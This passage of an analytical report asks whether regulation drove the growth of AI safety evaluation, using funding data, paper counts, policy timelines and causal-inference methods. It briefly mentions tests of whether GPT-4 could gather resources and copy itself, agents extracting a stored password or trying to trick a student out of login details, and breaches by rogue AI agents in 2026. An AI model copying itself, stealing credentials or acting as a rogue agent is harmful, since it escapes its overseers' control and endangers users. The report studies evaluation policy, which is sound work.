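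The dataset also excludes the British government's £100 million AI taskforce, which became UK AISI, from evaluation funding. It files the money under "field-building", a category for general support such as training programmes and regranting funds. There is a good case for moving it to evaluation, because UK AISI has been building a testing team since 2023. This would add $125 million, at the dataset's exchange rate of $1.25 to the pound, and raise the government share to 81%.

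| Treatment of the data | Government, $ million | Total, $ million | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 76.0 | 96.7 | 79% |
| Add Open Philanthropy's $25 million | 76.0 | 121.7 | 62% |
| Also move the British £100 million | 201.0 | 246.7 | 81% |
| Then use one year's budget for the British, Canadian and Australian institutes | 94.5 | 140.2 | 67% |

79% and 81% are close only because the original figure left out one large charitable sum and one large public sum, which happened to offset each other. Adding both sums more than doubled the total. Not all of the British money paid for tests, and counting only half of it gives a government share of 75%.

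The Canadian and Australian figures are budgets for several years, including future ones, so the table's last row counts only one year's money for those two institutes and UK AISI. Spread evenly, the Canadian and Australian budgets come to $7.3 million and $4.9 million a year. UK AISI's annual budget is about £50 million, or $62.5 million. This change lowers the government share to 67%. The comparison is still uneven, because charitable grants often cover several years too. A proper fix would be to record what each payer spent in each calendar year.

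Announced money may also never arrive. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, promised about $160 million in 2022, but the dataset records only $18.7 million in payments before the exchange collapsed that November. A government can likewise cut a five-year budget after announcing it.

The dataset records no funding for evaluation before 2024, although METR and Apollo Research were already working in 2023. They must have had funding, so it is either missing from the dataset or filed under another heading. Treating funding before 2024 as zero would make it look as if evaluation funding began only after governments had become involved. Another $83.6 million has no specific subject, mostly because donors reported it only in broad totals. Counting the British taskforce's money as evaluation funding would change the starting date as well as evaluation's share of the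 total, because that money dates from 2023.

The dataset's compiler searched recent years much more thoroughly than earlier ones, and warns that the event counts partly reflect this. The dataset has 33 events other than payments for 2022 and 2023, and 82 for the next two and a half years. Some of the increase is real, but it's impossible to tell how much from the counts alone. Funders' annual totals are safer for comparing years, as long as the funder kept the same categories.

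Commercial investment is another separate category. Gray Swan, a company that works on AI security and evaluation, raised $40 million from investors, equal to 41% of the dataset's total for evaluation. Adding this to grants would be misleading, because investors expect a return and the company may spend the money on other products. But leaving it out makes charities and governments look more important than they are.

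Even a correct figure for the government share of funding would not measure how much growth regulation caused. That share includes UK AISI's open grants, which count as funder preference, and leaves out what companies spend on legally required tests.

### Staff at testing organisations

Staff estimates also use categories that are too broad. In 2025, one researcher estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time in AI safety, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and related subjects. The same researcher's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. The 2025 total is 2.75 times the 2022 total, though part of the increase may come from counting more organisations.

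Three organisations on the technical list are in the evaluation category: UK AISI with 50 people, METR with 31 and Apollo Research with 19. Together they have 100 of the roughly 620 active technical staff, or 16%. The real number of evaluators is certainly higher, because each organisation is assigned only one category. All 40 people listed at Anthropic come under interpretability, so none of its testers count as evaluation staff. Commenters on the estimates also pointed out that many academics and company researchers work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation.

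The list is even less useful for measuring growth, because it has only one staff figure and one founding year per organisation. It dates UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research to 2023, so a yearly series built from it would show evaluation staff jumping from zero to 100 that year and then not growing. But new organisations hire gradually, and METR began in 2022 as a team called ARC Evals. The 2023 jump would be largely an effect of how the list was made, and would mislead anyone comparing staff numbers with the dates of laws.

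The total of 70 organisations also mistakenly counts Apart Research, a nonprofit, twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in the other. UK AISI has another 25 people on the policy list, which may be right if they do different work. The compiler used an AI search tool to help find organisations and estimated their size from their websites. Archived copies of staff pages, taken each December, would give better figures for past years.

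### Testing that stays inside companies

Like paper counts, grant records and nonprofit staff lists miss most of the testing that developers do before releasing a model. If a developer doubled its testing to satisfy a regulator, or because its models had become better at hacking, none of these measures would change much.

Companies rarely publish staff numbers or spending on testing, so system cards are the best public substitute. An analyst can count the evaluations that a developer reports for each major model and follow the same developer over several years. But a higher count doesn't necessarily mean more testing, because a transparency law could make a company disclose tests it was already running. Staff or spending figures would show whether testing itself had grown.

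### A minimum set of measures

Five series would cover most of what the three explanations predict, and outsiders could assemble them from public records.

| What to measure | Where to find it | Correction needed |
|---|---|---|
| New benchmarks | NeurIPS submissions, per 100 in the main track | From 2026, remove papers that only the wider scope lets in |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Conference papers, preprints and reports by testers | Have people check every entry, using one definition for all years |
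| Money for evaluation | Funders' grant records and institutes' accounts | Count spending by year, and show results with and without doubtful items |
| Evaluation staff | Archived staff pages of named organisations | Count people on the same date each year, including people who joined existing teams |
| Tests per major model | System cards and government institutes' reports | Follow the same developers, and note when disclosure rules changed |

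Combining these measures into one index would be a mistake, because benchmarks doubled in a period when safety papers rose sevenfold, and any average of the two would depend mostly on the weights. Each series should begin in 2021 or 2022 where records allow. For money, the first task is to find out who paid the evaluation nonprofits in 2022 and 2023, which would show whether charitable funding came before official demand.

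## Comparing the growth with the dates of laws, orders and summits

If a policy increased testing, the growth should begin once people had reason to act on the policy, and be larger in the work it covers than elsewhere. *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (Finkelstein 2004) used this reasoning to test whether American vaccine policies led companies to start more clinical trials. Finkelstein studied a 1986 fund that shielded makers of childhood vaccines from lawsuits, a 1991 recommendation to vaccinate all infants against hepatitis B, and a 1993 decision that Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, would pay in full for flu vaccination. Officials wanted more people to get existing vaccines, but the policies also made new vaccines more profitable. Finkelstein compared the six diseases the policies affected with 26 others.

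Finkelstein needed the comparison because vaccine trials were becoming more common anyway. New hepatitis B trials rose by 2 a year, from an average of 1.25 in 1983–86 to 3.25 in 1996–99. Trials for the average comparison disease rose by about 0.5 a year over the same period, so a rough estimate is that the policy added 1.5 hepatitis B trials a year. Using a regression to make this comparison across all the diseases and years, she estimated that the policy added 1.2 to 1.3 trials a year for each disease, about two and a half times the earlier average of 0.5. The estimate hardly changed when she used smaller comparison groups, such as nine diseases for which experts had considered a vaccine technically promising.

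The increase came about a year after each policy, which fits the six to eighteen months that people in the industry said it took to set up a trial. Before the policies, trials for the affected diseases had not been growing faster than the rest. The increase lasted until the data ended in 1999, which suggests that companies ran extra trials and did not just bring forward ones they had already planned.

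Finkelstein chose these policies because each began on a clear date that the industry had not anticipated, was likely to change companies' returns substantially, affected a limited set of diseases, and was not a response to new technology. AI policies meet few of these conditions.

### A chronology of the policies

For each policy, the table shows when people first had good reason to expect it, when it was adopted, and when it became binding. The first of these dates is often the hardest to establish.

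| Policy | First credible signal | Adoption | Binding date |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | 4 May 2023, White House meeting with AI executives | 21 July 2023 | None |
| Bletchley summit, UK | 7 June 2023, British announcement | 1–2 November 2023 | None |
| Executive Order 14110, US | 21 July 2023, White House statement that it was drafting an order | 30 October 2023 | 28 January 2024 for developers' reports, 26 July 2024 for testing guidance |
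| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose AI models | 14 June 2023, European Parliament's draft | Political deal in December 2023, in force on 1 August 2024 | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Seoul summit, South Korea | November 2023, announcement at Bletchley | 21–22 May 2024 | None, but companies promised safety frameworks by February 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | February 2024, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
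| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025, introduction of the bill | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 |

The EU first proposed its AI Act in April 2021, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enters into force* (2024). That date is too early for the Act's provisions on general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. According to the research group Convergence Analysis, earlier drafts would not have treated a system like ChatGPT as high-risk, and legislators wrote new provisions for such models after ChatGPT's release in 2022. These provisions fail Finkelstein's last condition because a new technology prompted them.

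The AI Act's *Article 55* requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (risk of large-scale harm) to evaluate those models. The duty has applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce it for the first year. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

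The American order had a much shorter timetable. According to Convergence Analysis, it gave the commerce secretary 90 days to make developers of the most powerful models share their safety test results, and set a 270-day deadline for government guidance on red teaming. The first requirement was to report tests, so a developer could comply without running many new ones. The two state laws likewise mainly require large developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents. Neither law was binding before 2026, so they could have contributed to growth up to 2025 only if people acted in anticipation of them.

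### How an interrupted time series works

An *interrupted time series* is a standard way to compare an outcome with a policy date. The analyst fits a trend to the data from before the policy and extends it past that date. The gap between the extended line and the later data is the estimated effect. The usual equation is

Y = a + b·t + c·D + d·(t − T)·D + error

Y is the outcome in month t, such as the number of evaluations testers completed. T is the month the policy began, and D is 0 before that month and 1 afterwards. The starting level is a, the monthly growth before the policy is b, the immediate jump when the policy began is c, and the change in monthly growth afterwards is d. The error term covers variation the lines don't explain.

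Suppose testers complete 10 evaluations a month at the start, and that number rises by 1 each month. A law in month 24 then adds a jump of 5 and raises the monthly increase from 1 to 1.5. In month 30, testers complete 48 evaluations. The old trend accounts for 40 of these and the law for the other 8, with 5 from the jump and 3 from six months of faster growth.

*Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) demonstrates the method on Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. The data cover 59 months, each with 600 to 1,100 hospital admissions for acute heart problems. After the ban, admissions were 11% lower than the earlier trend predicted. The method suits this case because the ban began on a single day and the heart risk from smoke fades quickly. Lung cancer would have been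 a poor outcome to study because it takes years to develop.

The tutorial by Lopez Bernal and colleagues originally had t in place of (t − T) in the equation's last term. They corrected this in 2020 because it could lead readers to misinterpret the results. In the example above, the original form would give c as −7 even though the law caused a jump of 5, because c would measure the gap between the two lines at month 0.

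The estimate is valid only if the old trend would have continued without the policy, nothing else changed the outcome at about the same time, and the outcome was recorded the same way throughout. Analysts should also choose the date and expected shape of the effect before looking at the outcome data, because trying several makes them more likely to mistake chance variation for an effect. The temptation to try several dates is strong with the AI Act, because an analyst could defend a date in 2021, 2023, 2024, 2025 or 2026.

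### People act before a law binds

Malani and Reif (2015), in *Interpreting Pre-trends as Anticipation*, studied American states that capped punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant. Caps reduce doctors' legal risk, so they may attract doctors to a state. The supply of doctors had started to rise well before states adopted the caps. When Malani and Reif ignored this early rise, they estimated that the caps increased the supply by 1.1%. When they treated it as a response to expected caps, they estimated an effect of 1.5% to 2.6% after adoption and 0.9% to 1.9% in each of the two years before. If the early rise was a response to expected caps, the first estimate was too low because the baseline years already contained part of the effect.

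Another possible explanation for the early rise is that states adopted caps because of the change in the supply of doctors, or for reasons connected with it. Malani and Reif offer no test that clearly separates this from anticipation. The same problem arises if testing increased before the EU's rules applied, because ChatGPT may have prompted both the tests and the law. Anticipated regulation and more capable models would both produce an early rise, so its timing isn't evidence for one over the other.

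Researchers who use policy dates usually assume "no anticipation", meaning that a policy has no effect before it begins. Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025) point out in *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation* that this seems true by definition, since causes come before their effects. But news of a policy can change behaviour before the policy begins, so the practical remedy is to date the policy from the news. Finkelstein did this with the vaccine compensation fund, which the government announced in 1986 and started in 1988. She dated it to 1987, the first full year companies expected it.

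That remedy depends on knowing when people began to take a policy seriously. It also requires including bills that failed. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required large developers to adopt safety protocols and test their models. Developers had some reason to prepare during the almost eight months between its introduction and its veto in September 2024, but a list of laws in force would omit the bill.

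Even a developer that never plans ahead must do some tests before the legal duties behind them take effect. The European Commission's *Recital 114*, part of the AI Act's explanatory text, calls for evaluations in particular before a provider first puts a model on the market. A company releasing a model in the week the duties began would therefore have had to test it earlier. If tests are dated by when they were run, some of the law's effect will appear before the law applied.

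Anticipation can also reduce the outcome before a law takes effect. Malani and Reif mention landowners who killed endangered species on their land before a law could stop them from developing it. An AI developer might put off building tests until it knows what the regulator wants. The AI Act calls for "standardised protocols". In August 2024 the Commission expected to finish its detailed Code of Practice by April 2025, but the code did not appear until July. If developers waited for the code, testing would have dipped in early 2025 and recovered afterwards, and an interrupted time series would exaggerate the law's effect.

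Postponing a law makes it easier to measure how much companies were acting in anticipation of it. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 delayed the duties for high-risk systems, such as recruitment and credit-scoring software, to December 2027 and August 2028. The main group of duties had been due in August 2026. If companies were testing this software because of the deadline, their spending on tests should have fallen or levelled off once they expected the delay. More capable models would not explain that change. But a study of the delay would cover only high-risk systems, because the duties for general-purpose models kept their original dates.

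### Papers appear months after the work begins

Finkelstein's results show how much the choice of outcome matters. Vaccines take seven or eight years from the start of clinical trials to approval. She found no increase in approvals during a policy's first six years, so a count after five years would have missed the later increase of 0.3 to 0.4 approvals a year for each affected disease.

AI papers are published faster, but the delay can still put them in a later year than the work they report. The submission deadlines of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three conferences in the count of safety papers, are a better guide than publication dates to when authors did the work.

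| Conference | 2023 papers due | 2024 papers due |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR | September 2022 | September 2023 |
| ICML | January 2023 | February 2024 |
| NeurIPS | May 2023 | May 2024 |

All the papers in the 2023 count therefore existed before the White House commitments in July. The 2024 count includes papers from both before and after the American order and the Bletchley summit. ICLR papers were due by 28 September 2023, a month before the order, and the research for most of them must have started months earlier.

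Safety papers rose from 1.5% of accepted papers in 2023 to 4.2% in 2024. ICLR accepted 2,260 papers in 2024, according to *Whose Safety?*. If its safety share was still 1.5%, it had about 34 safety papers, and the whole rise happened at the two conferences with later deadlines. If its share had already reached 4.2%, it had about 94, and the rise began too early for the order or the summit to have caused it. The second case seems more likely because the three conferences generally have similar safety shares, but a count of ICLR's safety papers would confirm or refute it.

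*Whose Safety?* also covers AAAI, another large AI conference, which accepted 2,517 papers for 2024. Researchers submitted these papers in August 2023, so including them would more than double the number of papers in the test that were finished before the order.

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which draws on a much larger body of articles, places the jump earlier, with safety research growing especially fast in 2023. An order signed on 30 October could have affected very few of the articles published that year. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 fits a 2023 jump better. ETO also defines safety differently, which may explain some of the difference between the two series.

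Some effects of the order would take even longer to appear in the conference count. Its guidance on red teaming was due in July 2024, after the last of that year's deadlines, so research that relied on the finished guidance could enter the count only from 2025.

### Five events within eight months

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The White House commitments followed on 21 July, the American order on 30 October and the Bletchley summit on 1 November. In November, Open Philanthropy also opened a large call for proposals on testing AI agents. A more capable model, three government actions and a funder's decision all came within about eight months.

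An interrupted time series can separate the effects of two events if they are far enough apart. *Impact of a two-dose varicella vaccination strategy and public health measures* fits one equation to monthly chickenpox cases in the Chinese city of Shengzhou, with breaks in July 2014, when the city began giving children two doses of vaccine, and January 2020, when broader public health measures began. It estimates drops of 0.75 and 1.36 monthly cases per 100,000 people. The researchers had 66 months of data in which only the first change was in place.

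The American order and the Bletchley summit were two days apart. In a monthly regression, the indicator variables for both would switch from 0 to 1 in November 2023, as would the one for the grant call, so the regression could estimate only their combined effect. Annual data are worse, because the indicators for GPT-4 and the White House commitments would also switch in the same year. More precise dates wouldn't help much, since an evaluation takes more than two days to design, run and publish.

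Lopez Bernal and colleagues treat events that coincide with a policy as confounders. Analysts who can't measure those events can add a group or outcome that the policy should not affect, compare places where the policy began at different times, or study what happens when a government withdraws it. The last method is possible here because the United States withdrew its order in January 2025, but by then many developers had other reasons to test.

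### Evaluation before the 2023 policies

Some important evaluation work came too early for any of these policies to have caused it. OpenAI gave early access to GPT-4 to ARC Evals, a team formed in 2022 that later became METR. ARC Evals tested whether the model could gather resources and copy itself, and the GPT-4 system card of March 2023 reports that the model could not do so effectively in these preliminary tests. OpenAI had also engaged more than 50 outside experts to probe the model. In May 2023, Toby Shevlane and colleagues from several AI companies and research groups published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which set out how developers could test models for dangerous capabilities and for the tendency to use them.

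No law or official commitment then required anyone to test whether a model could copy itself, so regulation was not necessary for dangerous-capability evaluation to begin. Shevlane and colleagues expected policymakers to need the results, but a general belief that governments will be interested is too weak to count as pressure from regulation.

Publication dates can mislead. ARC Evals published its first large study in August 2023, within weeks of the White House commitments. According to Convergence Analysis, the team gave 12 tasks to four AI agents. All four found a password stored in a file system, but none could trick a university student into giving away login details. The team must have designed the tasks and run most of the tests before the commitments, so sorting by publication date would wrongly place the work after the first American policy.

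These early cases are much better evidence of how the field started than of why it grew. In early 2024, Convergence Analysis described METR as arguably the only reputable outside organisation developing this kind of safety audit. Almost all the growth in outside testing was still to come, so regulation could have caused much of it without having caused the first tests.

### Fitting the conference series

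The annual conference data have five points before 2024 and three from then on. If t counts years from 2019 and the break is in 2024, the fitted equation for safety's percentage share of papers is

Share = 0.3 + 0.26·t + 2.5·D + 1.8·(t − 5)·D

Before 2024 the safety share rose by about a quarter of a percentage point a year. In 2024 it rose to 2.5 points above that trend, and its annual growth then increased by 1.8 points. The apparent lasting acceleration depends on the assumption that the share would otherwise have followed a straight line. New fields often grow by a constant percentage each year instead. The safety share grew by about 40% a year from 2019 to 2023, and extending that rate gives a different result.

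| Year | Actual share | Forecast from a straight line | Forecast from 40% annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4.2% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 8.3% | 2.2% | 4.0% |

The actual share is about twice the percentage-growth forecast in all three years. Under this model, safety research's share doubled once, in 2024, and then kept growing at its old rate. A single event such as the release of ChatGPT could cause a one-time doubling, whereas a lasting acceleration would suggest a cause that kept getting stronger, such as rising capability or a series of new laws. Eight annual figures are too few to show which model is right. The early figures also rest on very few papers. The 2019 share comes from nine, and leaving that year out raises the 2026 gap between the actual and forecast shares from a factor of 2.1 to 2.8.

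Both models show a jump in 2024, but most of the papers behind it are not evaluations. Papers on dangerous capabilities or red teaming make up at most 16% of the safety papers from 2024 or later, even assuming that all of them date from that period. The two largest subjects in the full series are interpretability and alignment training, which is training models to behave as their developers intend. Together they account for 48% of the series' safety papers, and no law in the chronology requires research on either.

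Safety subjects that testing rules don't cover, such as interpretability, can serve as *placebo outcomes*, meaning outcomes that the supposed cause should not affect. If interpretability research jumped as much as evaluation in 2024, a general rise in concern about AI would explain the shared increase better than regulation would. Testing rules could explain only the growth in evaluation beyond that shared increase. The comparison is imperfect because companies that signed the White House commitments also promised to advance interpretability research, and because a policy could attract researchers to safety in general who then choose subjects it never mentioned. It would therefore tend to understate the effect of regulation, but it would still be far more informative than the total number of safety papers.

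### What monthly data would add

A monthly series from January 2021 to December 2025 would have 60 points instead of five. It would show whether growth started in the spring of 2023, after GPT-4, or stayed on its old trend until the autumn. It would also let the analyst adjust for conference deadlines, which bring a rush of new papers at the same times each year. An increase that was under way by September 2023 could not be an effect of the American order, apart from work people did because they expected it.

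Preprints are the easiest papers to count by month, as long as the analyst uses the date of the first version. Keyword searches find about 74 safety preprints a month in 2023. If evaluation made up 15% of them, as it does among the conferences' safety papers, there would be only about 11 evaluation preprints a month, and chance could move that number between about 5 and 18. An analyst could see a doubling within a few months, but not a 10% increase. Companies publish less often. One collection has 59 research posts by OpenAI from 2016 to 2025, about six a year.

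Job advertisements for testers would date the growth more precisely than papers, because they appear soon after an employer decides to expand. They also often describe the work. Archived recruitment pages from METR, Apollo Research and the large developers could show whether hiring increased after GPT-4 or only after the autumn policies. Testing contracts would be just as useful, but companies rarely publish them.

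Even monthly data would not separate the effects of the order, the Bletchley summit and the grant call, but later policy dates are further apart. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 and California's law took effect five months later, so the number of tests per major model around those dates could show whether developers tested more when a rule became binding. The start of EU enforcement in August 2026 is less useful for this comparison because it came only weeks after the breaches by rogue AI agents.

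## Comparing countries and developers that face different rules

GPT-4, the American order and the Bletchley summit came too close together for dates alone to separate their effects. Comparing places can help, because a better model reaches most rich countries at about the same time, while a law binds some developers and leaves others alone. *Difference-in-differences* takes the change in a group that a rule covers and subtracts the change over the same period in a group that it doesn't cover:

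effect = (covered group after − covered group before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

Applying this subtraction to Finkelstein's vaccine data gave the rough estimate of 1.5 extra hepatitis B trials a year. The groups can start at different levels, but the method works only if both would have changed by the same amount without the law. Researchers call this condition *parallel trends*. Nobody can check it directly, because nobody can observe what the covered group would have done without the law, but it is more believable if the groups changed similarly before the law.

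### American stem-cell research after 2001

In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed, but scientists could still use private or state money for new lines. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured what happened to American research in the field.

The study counted later papers that cited 16 important stem-cell articles from before the funding rule, separately for authors in the United States and abroad. Because a falling American share might only have shown that science was spreading to other countries, the study did the same for 51 articles on RNA interference, a method of switching genes off. Both fields grew out of American breakthroughs in 1998 and spread abroad at similar rates until 2001, but the funding rule applied only to stem cells. The estimate is the change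 in the gap between American and foreign stem-cell work, minus the change in the same gap for RNA interference.

| Period | American stem-cell work, relative to what the comparison predicts |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% lower |
| 2002–03 | 59% lower |
| 2004–07 | 29% lower |

By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. A study that ended in 2003 would have found that the policy more than halved American output, and would have missed the recovery.

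The recovery happened partly because researchers found other money or partners. Output fell by about 33% at the top 25 American universities and 46% at other American institutions, and the top group recovered almost completely after 2003. Harvard, for example, founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 that had about $50 million in donor support by 2006. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 but not afterwards. If AI testers are as resourceful, losing a government programme could reduce their work for only two or three years.

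The measured American decline depended on the comparison field. Furman and colleagues rejected the seemingly obvious choice, research on adult and animal stem cells, because laboratories could switch to it when the rule blocked their first plan. The policy would then have changed the comparison field too. When they tried it anyway, the decline appeared only in 2002 and 2003.

Interpretability research has the same weakness when used as a comparison for AI evaluation. If a testing law creates jobs and some interpretability researchers take them, evaluation grows while interpretability shrinks, so comparing the two overstates the law's effect. RNA interference was a better control because its methods were so different that researchers could not easily move between the fields, which is true of few pairs of subjects in AI safety.

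Bush's decision also surprised scientists, although the 2000 election had already made them uncertain about future funding. The AI Act, by contrast, gave developers years of warning.

### Firms inside and outside Europe's carbon market

Countries differ in so many ways that a comparison of firms within one region is often more convincing. The EU's carbon market, which began in 2005, requires power stations and large factories to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Its entry rules apply to individual plants rather than to companies. Most plants that burn fuel are covered only if their thermal capacity exceeds 20 megawatts, so the scheme could cover a firm with one large boiler but not a similar firm with several small ones.

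*Environmental policy and directed technological change* (Calel and Dechezlepretre, 2016) used these entry rules to estimate the effect on patents. The market increased low-carbon patenting by up to 10% among the firms it regulated, without reducing their patents for other technologies. It had no detectable effect on firms outside the market.

For Europe as a whole, the increase in low-carbon patenting was only about 1%. An effect of 10% on regulated firms and zero on everyone else gives 1% overall if the regulated firms produce about a tenth of the patents. In a comparison of European and American totals, ordinary differences between the two economies could easily hide an effect that small.

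Universities write most AI evaluation papers, and the AI Act does not require universities to test anything. The number of tests run on each major model would therefore be a much better measure of the effect of a legal duty to test than the number of papers.

### What the country contrasts can show

| Place | Rules for developers | Government testing |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Binding duty to evaluate models with systemic risk | The AI Office can request information and commission tests |
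| United Kingdom | No law specific to the most advanced models | A large institute that tests models before and after release |
| China | Security assessment before a generative AI service opens to the public, since August 2023 | Officials also test services when companies register them |
| Japan | A 2025 law that promotes AI and sets no penalties | A small institute, founded in 2024 |
| Singapore | Voluntary testing frameworks | An institute and state-backed testing schemes |
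| United States | No federal duty since January 2025, though California's law has applied since January 2026 | A federal centre that tests under voluntary agreements |

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes research on more than 30 advanced systems in two years, though no British law made developers cooperate. This is evidence against binding law as the main cause of growth, because evaluation should then have grown most in China and the EU and least in Britain. It is still consistent with regulatory pull, which includes tests that a government runs for its own use. Comparing Britain with the EU therefore means comparing two kinds of government demand.

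Japan and Singapore are closer to a world without regulation, but they have few developers of leading models, and their governments also promote testing. In 2025 a Singaporean pilot paired 17 organisations that used AI with 16 specialist testing companies, and no law required any of them to take part.

China provides the clearest examples of tests that exist because of a rule. A technical standard from early 2024 calls for companies to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, draw 1,000 of them, and get acceptable answers at least 90% of the time. China's internet regulator had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024, 64 of them in 2023 and 238 in 2024.

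The total rose from 64 to 238 partly because the rules applied for only four and a half months of 2023. The monthly rate rose by roughly 40%, from about 14 to 20. These assessments also deal heavily with political content, so they provide little evidence about whether Chinese regulation increased dangerous-capability evaluation.

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based consultancy, counted roughly 26 Chinese papers a month on the safety of advanced models in the year to mid-2025, more than double the rate of the year before. The worldwide keyword count of safety preprints also doubled each year, on average, between 2023 and 2025. The two counts use different definitions, but China's growth looks similar to worldwide growth, so it is not evidence that China's early rules produced extra research.

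Neither count isolates evaluation, and no known series tracks evaluation papers by country under one definition. Adding authors' affiliations to the classified conference papers would produce one with fairly little work.

### When the units decide the answer

Even perfect counts by country could be compared in more than one way. Suppose evaluation's share of AI papers rises from 2% to 4% in Europe after a law, and from 3% to 6% in America without one.

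| Measure | Europe | America | Estimated effect of the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in percentage points | +2 | +3 | −1 point |
| Growth factor | 2 | 2 | None |

Both estimates use the same four figures. The first assumes that without the law Europe would have gained three points, as America did, and reached 5%. The second assumes that Europe would have doubled its share, as America did, and reached 4%.

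Earlier data can help an analyst choose between ratios and levels. If the shares a few years before were 1% in Europe and 1.5% in America, both had doubled by the time of the law, which supports using ratios. If they were 1% and 2%, both had gained one percentage point, which supports using levels. A single earlier measurement is still weak evidence.

Furman and colleagues used ratios, which suited fields growing at very different speeds. Papers citing the RNA interference articles rose from fewer than 1,000 in 2000 to more than 5,000 in 2004. Ratios are probably the better starting point for AI evaluation too, because its growth has looked closer to a fixed percentage each year than to a fixed number of papers. But if a law's estimated effect is negative in levels and zero in ratios, the data do not support a claim that the law reduced evaluation.

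Comparing evaluation with another subject can change the answer again. Suppose interpretability's share rises from 2% to 3% in Europe and from 2% to 4% in America. European evaluation would then have grown by a third relative to interpretability, because evaluation doubled while interpretability grew by half. American evaluation would not have grown relative to interpretability, because both doubled. By the method used for stem cells, the law would seem to have raised evaluation by 33%.

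Comparing only two regions also can't show how much their shares would have drifted apart by chance. A single large grant to a European university could produce the same pattern as a law. One remedy is a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix of places without the policy, chosen to match the treated place's record before the policy began. *The Effect of Targeted Increases in Science Funding* applies this method to California, which in 2004 committed $3 billion over ten years to stem-cell research. California produced 20% more stem-cell publications than its synthetic control.

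California could be compared with many other American states, but very few countries have had serious AI research and no new AI policy since 2023, so a synthetic Europe would have few countries to draw on.

### Why the effects of a rule cross borders

The AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever its head office is. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore have the same duties in Europe as the French developer Mistral. A difference-in-differences comparison measures only how much more the Act changed European developers than American ones. If the Act led all four companies to run five more tests per model, the estimated effect would be zero.

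Developers usually use the same underlying model for customers everywhere, so once a company has tested it for hacking ability, it has no reason to repeat the test for each country. A developer could still, in theory, test only the version it sells in Europe.

Researchers also collaborate across borders. The stem-cell study found that international collaboration softened the American decline. A paper on AI evaluation with authors in Boston and Paris belongs to both sides of the comparison. Crediting half of it to each side is reasonable for describing national output, but misleading for estimating the law's effect if European money paid for the whole project, because half of the paper would then count toward the American total.

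Government institutes share their work too. British officials test American models, and in late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. UK AISI has also offered its testing software, Inspect, for free since May 2024. It is hard to attribute a test to one country's policy when a Californian company runs it on British software.

Sharing usually makes a law's effect look too small, because the comparison group benefits as well. Movement of testers between countries makes it look too large. If a European law draws one tester from Boston to Brussels, Europe gains one and America loses one. Difference-in-differences then gives an estimated effect of two testers, although the number worldwide hasn't changed.

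Secrecy also makes American testing harder to count. CAISI says its agreements allow testing in classified environments and let evaluators from across the government take part. Developers also frequently give it models with reduced or no safeguards. If secret testing is more common in America than in Europe, public counts will understate American evaluation more than European evaluation.

### The American reversal

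Comparing the same developers with and without a federal duty avoids some of these problems. This comparison is possible because President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

The order had used the Defense Production Act to require companies training models with more than 10^26 computing operations to tell the government about their training, their protections against theft of the finished model, and their red-team test results. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting this information every quarter, but it never finalized the rule.

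These reporting duties ended when the order was repealed. Little testing could have depended on them, because no developer had yet released a model known to exceed the threshold. The absence of a fall in testing after the repeal is therefore only weak evidence against regulation as a cause of the growth.

The AI Safety Institute, the order's best-known creation, outlasted the order itself. It was established under the order in November 2023, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. The institute was renamed CAISI in June 2025 and was to lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks and look for backdoors and other weaknesses in foreign systems. That September, it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

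The institute's testing agreements survived as well. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the centre renegotiated both to reflect the new administration's priorities and added three more companies in May 2026. But Tom's Hardware reports that a new director of the centre was pushed out after four days, following White House concern about his ties to Anthropic, and that Congress had not given the centre permanent legal standing.

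In June 2026 the administration moved back towards more testing when Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave three agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark for hacking ability. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) lists the agencies as the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency. The agencies also decide how capable a model must be to become a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days' access before the model goes to its first outside users.

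An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, and the White House postponed the signing over fears for American competitiveness. The final text creates no licence or permit, and Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) notes that it expressly disclaims any authority to require one.

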